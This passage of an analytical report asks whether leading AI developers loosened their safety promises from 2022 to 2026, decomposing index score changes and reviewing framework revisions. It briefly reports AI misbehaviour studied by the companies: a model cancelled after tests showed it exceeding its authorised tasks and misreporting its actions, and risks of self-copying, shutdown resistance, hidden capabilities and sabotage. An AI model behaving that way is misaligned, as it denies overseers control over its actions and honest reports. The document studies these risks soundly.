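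These instruments partly miss the state rules that Chinese companies work under. National regulations require the companies to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before deployment, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company can comply with all these rules without publishing anything that an American researcher could score. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their indicators may reflect Western assumptions, for example about how governments oversee companies. They had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searching, and the Future of Life Institute gives its experts a summary of the Chinese rules, but neither step fully solves the problem.

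China's rules only partly explain its companies' low scores, because the institute found no binding national regulation or standard there that explicitly deals with frontier risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Chinese companies probably do more about content and data security than the scores reflect, but we have little reason to think they are doing a lot of undisclosed work on the most severe risks.

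### Which measure suits which question

The best way to tell whether companies weakened their promises is to apply criteria like SaferAI's to successive versions of the same framework. SaferAI's own earlier scores are unsuitable because its 2024 assessment covered all of a company's public documents, not only its framework. The transparency index can show whether companies became more secretive, provided we compare only companies and indicators that appear in both editions. The White House study measures only whether the companies that signed could show, by the end of 2024, that they had done what they said they would. Attacking the models is a better way to measure the strength of their safeguards than reading about them.

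The AI Safety Index is the best choice for comparing established developers with entrants at a single date, since it covers all but one of the companies in the table. Dividing a change into within-firm and entry effects requires the same measure at two dates, with both groups included. Only the AI Safety Index and the transparency index come close to meeting this requirement.

None of the four instruments covers 2022. The White House commitments began in July 2023, and the transparency index first appeared that October. The AI Safety Index also started after 2022, since it comes out about twice a year and the 2026 edition is its fourth. No company had a safety framework in 2022, so every company would score zero for that year on SaferAI's criteria, and any later framework would count as an improvement. Scoring old disclosures would be fairer, but Wang and colleagues found that companies often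 remove documents from their websites.

For 2022 and most of 2023, we have to rely on surviving technical papers, system cards, policies and news reports. Companies chose what to include in their own documents, and journalists are more likely to hear about a test a company skipped than one it carried out properly. We can use these sources to show that a particular company started or stopped a practice, but not to calculate a reliable industry average for the time when ChatGPT came out.

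## Calculating each source's share of the change

Economists have a similar problem when the average productivity of a country's factories changes. Existing factories may have improved, more productive ones may have opened, or less productive ones may have closed. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) gives a formula for separating these sources, and it works just as well for safety scores.

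### The formula

If every company counts equally, the formula is:

Change in average = (S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + x(S₁ − X₁)

The stayers are the companies on the list in both years. Their average score is S₁ in the first year and S₂ in the second. E₂ is the average score of the companies that joined the list, and e is their share of the second year's list. X₁ is the average score of the companies that left, and x is their share of the first year's list.

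The within-firm change, S₂ − S₁, is the amount the average would have changed if no companies had joined or left. The entry effect, e(E₂ − S₂), depends on how many companies joined and how they compare with the stayers in the same year. The exit effect, x(S₁ − X₁), is negative when the companies that left had scored better than the stayers, because losing them pulls the average down.

These terms always add up exactly to the change in the average, because the formula is the second year's average, S₂ + e(E₂ − S₂), minus the first year's, S₁ − x(S₁ − X₁).

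The inspector's three companies drop from 6 to 5 while a fourth enters with a 2. The within-firm change is −1, and the entry effect is ¼ × (2 − 5) = −0.75. Together they account for the average's whole fall from 6 to 4.25.

Some older methods compare new companies with the first year's average instead, so they can attribute a decline to newcomers that had no part in it. Suppose the fourth company had scored 5, like everyone else that year. Its arrival would not change the average, and the formula gives it an entry effect of zero. An older method would give it ¼ × (5 − 6) = −0.25, because it compares the newcomer with the first year's average of 6, which no company reaches any more. When Melitz and Polanec compared the methods on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, errors of this kind came to as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth.

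The formula is only bookkeeping, though, and can't show whether the newcomers caused the stayers' decline.

### The transparency index, 2024 to 2025

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gave 14 developers an average score of 57.9 out of 100. A year later, Wan and colleagues gave 13 developers an average of 40.7. (One passage in the later paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average matches only the totals given elsewhere in the paper, 46 and 31.) Nine companies were on both lists.

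| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

Four companies joined the list: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and the image company Midjourney (14). They averaged 21.5, so the entry effect is 4/13 × (21.5 − 49.2) = −8.5. Five left: the joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (85), Aleph Alpha (75), Microsoft (62), Stability AI (58) and Adept (33). They had averaged 62.6, so the exit effect is 5/14 × (55.3 − 62.6) = −2.6. On this calculation, the new companies account for about half of the 17.2-point fall and the companies that stayed for about a third.

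But the companies on this list don't represent the frontier well. Midjourney, which doesn't make language models, accounts for 2.2 points of the entry effect. The exit effect mostly reflects which companies were willing to take part. Microsoft, for example, was still making models but declined to prepare a report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the index, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Large improvements by two business-software suppliers, IBM and Writer, also hide a decline among the other seven stayers, which fell by 14.6 points on average.

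So we should repeat the calculation with frontier companies only. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 51.75 in 2024 and 38.25 in 2025, a within-firm change of −13.5. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 24, which gives an entry effect of 3/7 × (24 − 38.25) = −6.1. The larger source is now the companies that were already on the list, which account for more than two-thirds of the decline.

Using a different formula can also reverse the result. Comparing the three newcomers with the 2024 average of 51.75 would give an entry effect of −11.9 and leave only −7.7 for the other four. That comparison would be a mistake because the other four were far below 51.75 by 2025.

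Meta accounts for 54% of the within-firm fall (29 of the 54 points that the four companies lost in total). But Meta only reached the frontier in July 2024, two months after the 2024 index came out. Under a strict reading of the four-month rule, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stay on the 2024 list, and their average fell 8.3 points, from 49.0 to 40.7. Meta and Mistral then count as entrants along with the other three. The five entrants average 24.2, and the entry effect grows to −10.3, which makes entry the larger source of the decline again.

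Neither way of classifying Meta is entirely satisfactory. If we count it as an entrant, the calculation leaves out its drop from 60 to 31, because the formula uses only an entrant's second score. But if we keep it on the 2024 list, it seems odd to leave out Mistral, which reached the frontier in the same month and lost even more points.

| Companies included | Within-firm change | Entry effect | Exit effect | Total | Entry's share of the fall |
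|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −6.1 | −8.5 | −2.6 | −17.2 | 49% |
| Frontier only, Meta present from the start, no Mistral | −13.5 | −6.1 | 0 | −19.6 | 31% |
| Frontier only, Meta and Mistral present from the start | −18.2 | −3.8 | 0 | −22.0 | 17% |
| Frontier only, Meta and Mistral as entrants | −8.3 | −10.3 | 0 | −18.6 | 55% |

The starting year also matters a lot. Wan and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025 Anthropic gained 10 points, Google gained 1 and OpenAI lost 13, so their average fell by less than a point. If Meta, which lost 23, is included, the average fall is 6.25 points, almost exactly the size of the entry effect for xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

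Unusually, every company on the list wrote its own report in 2024. They disclosed information they had never published before, which added 14.2 points to the average score, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Part of the later fall may have been a reversal of that gain. This explains little of OpenAI's fall, however, because its score had risen by only 1 point in 2024.

### How far the changed questions undermine the result

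The within-firm change is much less reliable than the entry effect because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. The within-firm change compares the two years' answers, so any increase in the questions' difficulty looks like a decline in openness. The entry effect compares two groups of companies on the same 2025 questions.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on how much harder the new questions were. Suppose they lowered every company's score by the same number of points. In the calculation for all companies, a reduction of more than 6.1 points would mean that the nine stayers became more open. In the frontier calculation with Meta present from the start, a reduction of more than 7.4 points would make entry the larger source of the change.

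Nobody has measured how much the harder questions lowered scores. For a rough guess, we could assume that Google and Anthropic disclosed as much in 2025 as in 2024, so that their average loss of 5.5 points came entirely from harder questions. Taking 5.5 points off the frontier companies' fall leaves a within-firm change of −8.0, still somewhat larger than the entry effect of −6.1. If Meta and Mistral are counted as entrants, the same subtraction leaves a within-firm change of only −2.8, against an entry effect of −10.3. The assumption may well be wrong, especially for Anthropic, which wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

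It is harder to blame the new questions for the declines at OpenAI and Meta, which faced the same questions as Google but lost 8 and 23 points more, respectively. The improvements at IBM and Writer also show that a company could do well on the new questions if it wanted to. I wouldn't put much trust in the average of −13.5, but at least OpenAI and Meta probably disclosed less.

The entry effect has a different weakness, because xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't write their own reports. If each had taken part and gained 14.2 points, as the average company did in 2024, the three would have averaged 38.2, against 38.25 for the four older companies, and the entry effect would almost disappear. They would probably have gained less, since OpenAI gained so little from the same process, but the entry effect could still be much smaller than 6.1 points.

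### The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

The four sets of grades below come, in order, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the index's July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
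| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **1.40** | **1.56** | **1.27** |

The average fell by 0.282 between December 2025 and July 2026. The eight companies in both editions account for 0.164 of that, and Mistral's arrival on the list accounts for the other 0.118.

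Mistral reached the frontier two years before the institute started grading it in 2026, so the effect of adding it isn't really an entry effect. To see what changed at the frontier in those months, it's better to leave Mistral out and look at the eight stayers.

Almost all of the eight companies' decline came from the more recent arrivals. Anthropic lost 0.01, OpenAI 0.03 and Google DeepMind 0.07, which together lowered the average of the eight by only 0.014. xAI lost 0.52 and DeepSeek 0.55, and both dropped from a D to an F, with their largest losses in governance and information sharing. Z.ai and Alibaba also declined, while Meta gained 0.22. These five newer companies lowered the average by 0.150, which counts as change after entry.

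The changes in the top companies' scores are too small to mean much. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, a company's score would be an average of 42 grades, and one reviewer marking it one notch lower in one domain would reduce the score by about 0.007. Anthropic's loss equals one or two such markdowns. Two reviewers had also left since the previous edition and one had joined, which could easily produce differences of this size. The losses at xAI and DeepSeek are much larger, equivalent to every reviewer marking the company down by more than one notch in every domain.

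By contrast, in the longest available comparison, from December 2024 to July 2026, the overall average barely moved, from 1.25 to 1.27. The average for the six companies in both editions rose by 0.382, but the addition of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which were graded badly, lowered the overall average by 0.359 and almost cancelled out that improvement.

| Period and treatment of Meta | Established developers | Change after entry | Companies added to the list | Total |
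|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to July 2026, Meta as entrant | −0.014 | −0.150 | −0.118 | −0.282 |
| December 2025 to July 2026, Meta as established | +0.014 | −0.178 | −0.118 | −0.282 |
| December 2024 to July 2026, Meta as entrant | +0.325 | +0.057 | −0.359 | +0.023 |
| December 2024 to July 2026, Meta as established | +0.437 | −0.055 | −0.359 | +0.023 |

Meta's classification matters less here than in the transparency index. For the shorter period, it decides whether the established developers' contribution falls slightly below zero or slightly above. For the longer one, it decides whether the newer companies improved a little or got a little worse after they arrived. In both periods, the established developers account for little or none of any decline. (Z.ai doesn't meet the four-month rule, but leaving it out of the shorter comparison only changes the stayers' fall from 0.164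 to 0.153.)

The rise since 2024 is somewhat uncertain because the test changed between editions. The first edition used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the later ones used 33, 35 and 37. OpenAI gained 0.78 in the first seven months, when the number of indicators changed most, so some of that gain may reflect the change in the test rather than a change at OpenAI. As with the transparency index, the estimated effect of the added companies is more reliable, because it depends only on the July 2026 grades.

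We can calculate only the entry effect for the whole period since the end of 2023, because the index has no grades that old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind averaged 2.32 in July 2026. Adding Meta, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral lowers the average to 1.32, an entry effect of about −1.0 on a scale that ends at 4.3. If we count Meta as an established developer, the effect is −0.74. Both effects are large compared with the other figures in the table.

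The length of the comparison also affects how a company's decline is classified. In a comparison of December 2025 with July 2026, xAI's decline between those dates is within-firm change, because xAI had already entered. In a comparison that starts in 2023, the same decline is part of the entry effect, because only xAI's latest grade counts. Both classifications are correct, but shorter comparisons tend to show less entry and more within-firm change.

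The companies that arrived after 2023 lower the average in both indexes, but the results for the established developers differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 according to the transparency index, while the experts' grades for all three were higher in 2026 than at the end of 2024. The companies may have become more secretive about things like training data and computing power while improving their testing and safety policies. The difference could also come from changes to both indexes' questions, which lowered scores in one and raised them in the other.

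### Weighting companies by their users

An equal-weight average gives Mistral as much weight as OpenAI. Melitz and Polanec instead weight each manufacturing firm by its market share, so bigger firms count for more. We could do the same with each AI company's share of users. The formula stays the same, except that e becomes the new companies' share of users instead of their share of the list.

Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so the user shares below are invented.

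xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were three of the seven companies in the frontier version of the transparency index in 2025, or 43% of the list. If they served only 10% of users, weighting companies by users instead of equally would shrink the entry effect from −6.1 to 0.1 × (24 − 38.25) = −1.4, assuming the average score in each group stayed the same. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would then account for about 90% of the decline, compared with 69% under equal weighting.

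The same thing happens to the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026. With equal weights, the three established developers account for less than a tenth of the eight stayers' decline. If they served 90% of users in equal parts, and the other five companies shared the remaining 10%, the user-weighted decline would be 0.057 instead of 0.164. More than half of it would come from the established developers, even though their grades hardly changed. This is because a small loss at a company with many users can outweigh a large loss at a company with few.

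With user weights, the average can also change because users switch companies, which equal weights leave out. Suppose a tenth of all users switched from Anthropic to xAI. At the July 2026 grades, the weighted average would fall by 0.1 × (2.66 − 0.65) = 0.20, more than the whole decline of the eight stayers, even if neither company changed anything. Melitz and Polanec separate this effect from changes in the firms themselves by splitting the stayers' part of the formula into the change in their unweighted average and the change in how strongly a firm's size goes together with its score. We'd want the same separation for AI companies, since customers moving to a less careful company doesn't mean any company has loosened its practices.

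The right weights depend on the harm. For bad medical advice or conversations that encourage self-harm, weighting by users makes sense, because a company with ten times as many users has about ten times as many chances to hurt someone. But users are hard to count when a company releases models that anyone can download. DeepSeek, for example, cannot know how many people run its models on their own machines, so counting only its own customers would understate its importance.

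The number of users may hardly matter for the worst outcomes. A single person could misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and a thief needs to steal the model files from only one company.

### When the average is the wrong target

If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, we care about the chance that at least one of them does, and an average can be a bad guide to that. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 97.03%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.97%.

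Now suppose that all three developers double their risk to 2%, or that a fourth enters with a risk of 5%, or that both happen.

| Situation | Average risk per developer | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers at 1% | 1% | 2.97% |
| All three double their risk to 2% | 2% | 5.88% |
| Three at 1%, plus an entrant at 5% | 2% | 7.82% |
| Three at 2%, plus an entrant at 5% | 2.75% | 10.59% |

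Loosening alone and entry alone each raise the average from 1% to 2%, so the formula would rate them as equally bad. But loosening raises the chance of a disaster by 2.9 percentage points and entry raises it by 4.9, because the entrant adds its own risk without reducing the risk from the other three.

Even a very careful entrant can therefore make the world more dangerous. If the fourth developer had a risk of only 0.5%, the average risk per developer would fall from 1% to 0.875%, which would appear as an improvement on an index, but the chance of a disaster would still rise from 2.97% to 3.46%.

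The example also shows where effort does the most good. Suppose the overall risk is at its worst case of 10.59%, and regulators could either bring the three older developers back down to 1% each or bring the entrant down to 1%. Fixing all three older developers lowers the overall risk to 7.82%, while fixing only the entrant lowers it to 6.82%.

Several of the assumptions are debatable. Developers' risks probably aren't independent, because they use similar methods and may all miss the same flaw, so a fourth developer would add less risk than the table shows. A careful entrant could also take customers and researchers away from a careless company, which might lower the total. The percentages were chosen to make the point. If the entrant's risk were 2% instead of 5%, the chance of a disaster would be 4.91%, and loosening by the other three would be the larger source of the increase. Nobody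 knows how to turn a grade of 0.65 or 2.66 into a probability, so we can't do this calculation for real companies.

One rough alternative is to look at the lowest grade instead of the average. In the four editions of the AI Safety Index, the lowest grade went to Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral in turn, all of which reached the frontier after 2023. But a careless company can only cause a disaster on this scale if its models are capable enough, and Mistral's have fallen well behind the frontier. A slightly careless company with the most capable model may well be more dangerous than a very careless one that is far behind.

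## Checking the record of the established developers

The two indexes give conflicting results on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic got better or worse. A total score can't show which promises a company dropped or which tests it added, so we have to go through the documents and release decisions company by company. Some changes weakened a promise or practice, some strengthened one, and many only changed the wording.

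In 2022 developers didn't routinely test language models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, reported some early tests, including an outside group's tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic published its safety framework that September, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three now promise and test far more than they did when ChatGPT came out, and any loosening is a retreat from what they promised in 2023 or later.

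### OpenAI

OpenAI left its first framework unchanged until April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Both the original and the revised version allowed the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so this change was less serious than it sounds.

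OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept only High and Critical. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that the lower levels could be called useless, since everyone had agreed to the release of medium-risk models, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. A second critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes the more serious complaint that OpenAI committed to little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation.

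OpenAI narrowed the range of risks that could block a release. It removed persuasion from its framework and explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but none would stop a release. OpenAI now tracks only risks that meet five criteria. One is that severe harm would follow at once or be impossible to prevent once under way, so slow political manipulation may not qualify. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown from the tracked risks to a list for further research. SaferAI noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the current framework lacks the 2023 version's dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk.

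OpenAI also tightened some practices. It gave AI self-improvement its own category and started studying whether models hide their abilities during tests. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for checks that had once taken months. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) also repeats an allegation that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. The sources were anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than a published policy. However, OpenAI said it revised the framework partly because it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, which fits the claim that each model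 was getting less testing time.

OpenAI was also late with some system cards. It released its Deep Research agent in early February 2025 and the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model.

The Critical threshold first affected OpenAI's work in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown.

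Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

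Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It allowed some Astra training to continue under the stricter controls, and it launched GPT-6 Astra in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", and the halt ends once OpenAI decides it has specified safeguards. Even so, the company delayed valuable work at a threshold it had set years earlier.

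Later in September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Neither trait is among the framework's three tracked categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement), so OpenAI seems to have been more cautious than the core of its written promise required. It gave up less than the cancellation suggests, though, because it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old.

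### Google DeepMind

Most of the loosening at Google DeepMind came in one revision of its framework, from version 2.0 (February 2025) to version 3.0 (September 2025). SaferAI compared the two texts.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI is speeding up AI research dangerously | Progress well above 2020–2024 rates, for example double | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
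| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Updating the safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | DeepMind "will" update it | DeepMind "may" update it if it considers this necessary |
| Evidence to monitor after release | Four kinds, including misuse incidents and continued testing | Unspecified "post-market monitoring" |
| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

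The new wording isn't always more permissive. Progress could be "substantially accelerating" before it doubles, so DeepMind might act earlier than it would have under the old version. But under the old version, outsiders could at least try to check whether progress had doubled, and they could ask a named council why it had approved a release. DeepMind also began to allow comparisons with competitors' models when judging how much risk a release adds.

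The same revision also broadened DeepMind's framework, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanding oversight of models used inside the company, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed the closely related risk of persuasion from its own framework. Since two leading companies moved in opposite directions on much the same problem, it seems unlikely that research had settled the matter.

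DeepMind tightened some of its promises in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026. It added lower thresholds so that it assesses some risks before they become severe. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it had previously recommended the second of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. It now adds protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research centre GovAI, calls the update a meaningful improvement but criticises the new governance section for not specifying who can block a release.

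Google DeepMind didn't restore what it had removed in 2025. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the research threshold still refers to "historical rates" and the overseer is still an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company, not for internal use or further development.

DeepMind also published a model card late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later, so people were using the model before they could read about its safety tests. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still found DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

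### Anthropic

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than the other two. Its public change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists seven revisions between October 2024 and May 2026. When it released the first, the company admitted that it had not fully followed the original policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to show the promised safety margin.

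Anthropic considered the risk minimal, and a three-day delay is trivial. But it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. This may well improve the tests, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for twice as long.

A small revision in May 2025 is more troubling, because Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. The standard is part of the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, and covers protection against theft of the model weights. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally, and called the revision minor.

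By far the biggest loosening came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company removed that language, and with it the implied promise to pause. Protection against weight theft by state-level attackers became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place, so the loosening affected what it would do for future, more dangerous models.

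The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and the company broadened that footnote in the policy's second version. Some of the loosening happened well before 2026, and few people noticed it at the time.

Version 3.0 also dropped a safety threshold at an awkward time. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI makes two years of progress happen in one. In Anthropic's favour, it still published a report on the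 risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic added other obligations in return. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models used inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. It sets nonbinding public safety goals in a roadmap. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to request external review of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but did not commit it to doing so.

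Anthropic's conduct that spring was stricter than its policy. The policy had never treated cyberattacks as a full category, only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 dropped even that reference without explanation. Yet in April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

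### Changes at all three companies

Experts on the 2026 AI Safety Index noticed the same retreat, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger limit. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The company-by-company details appear to come from one reviewer. The framework texts support the finding more strongly for Anthropic and DeepMind. OpenAI is the least clear case, because it kept the halt at the Critical threshold but allowed itself to adjust its requirements if rivals did less.

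The same four companies also reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Dropping such a ban loosens a published promise, though people disagree about whether military bans belong under AI safety. Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract when the department demanded unrestricted use.

Outside testing has grown since 2022, but its independence is limited. The reviewers credited OpenAI with working with a wide range of outside testers, and all three companies have established partnerships and pay people to report flaws. But OpenAI and DeepMind offer to pay their testers, and almost no company lets a truly independent party review its safety evaluations. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". None of the companies ran a trial to measure how much its flagship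 model helps people do harm.

The table sorts the main changes since each company published its first framework.

| Company | Loosened | Tightened | Mostly reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Persuasion and self-copying no longer tracked (April 2025); late or missing system cards (2025); reported cuts in testing time (2025) | Separate self-improvement category (April 2025); wider monitoring and a training pause (August 2026); GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled (September 2026) | Low and medium levels dropped (April 2025); separate document on legal compliance (May 2026) |
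| Google DeepMind | Numbers, named councils and firm wording removed (September 2025); late model card (2025) | Manipulation threshold (September 2025); earlier thresholds and stronger security (April 2026) | Misalignment merged with AI research risks (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | Longer test interval (October 2024); narrower security standard (May 2025); pause promise and lower research threshold dropped (February 2026) | ASL-3 safeguards (May 2025); Risk Reports (February 2026); Mythos Preview restricted and more power for the trust (April 2026) | Statement that it is free to pause (April 2026) |

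### Learning or weakening?

The companies can reply that they learned from experience, and that their practices grew stronger even as their promises became less absolute. Anthropic makes the best case for this. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it wrote the original when language models were essentially chat interfaces. It left the higher safety levels mostly undefined and expected to fill them in later. It also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act.

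The thresholds turned out to be much less clear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low. But a high score on these tests doesn't show that a model would help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some of the promised protection may not be achievable, since RAND judged its highest security level "currently not possible".

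Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A softer promise might therefore lead to more honest reports. They disliked version 3.0 at first, but decided it was better for the company to weaken a promise openly than to leave in place one it wouldn't follow.

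SaferAI accepts that some revisions reflect learning, or change only what a company publishes. But it objects that outsiders can't tell such revisions from weakening when a company gives no reasons. DeepMind's 2025 revision has this problem, because the company didn't explain why it removed the numbers and the names of the councils. OpenAI did better by publishing a change log and general reasons for its revision. SaferAI credits Anthropic with extensive public reasoning for version 3.0, but the reasoning doesn't cover everything Anthropic removed.

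Good reasons make a change easier to judge, but the change can still be a loosening. Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Learning that some safeguards are infeasible is therefore a reason to expect a pause, and doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise. To justify that, Anthropic must also argue that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good because less careful rivals would take the lead. Experience with the policy did little to test this argument, since Anthropic never paused under the old promise.

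The companies' experience also suggests that firm promises work. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content because its old policy required it to meet the ASL-3 standard. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra at a threshold in its own framework. If binding promises led to some of the best safety work of the period, removing them is a loss, even if the companies are behaving well for now.

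The pattern of changes is suspicious too. The companies mostly added things to monitor and report, and mostly removed obligations to stop and numbers that outsiders could check. Experience should sometimes show that a rule about stopping was too lax, but it's hard to find a revision that made one stricter. The companies do sometimes tighten other standards, as DeepMind did with its security standard for protecting models.

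Even so, the practical half of the companies' reply is largely right. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although it had no written commitment on cyberattacks, and it paused general releases in November after dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI cancelled a nearly finished model. Companies that had stopped caring about safety wouldn't have done these things. But a company can reverse a voluntary decision at any time without breaking its word, so outsiders have less to rely on than they did under the old promises.

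### Which measures fell and which rose

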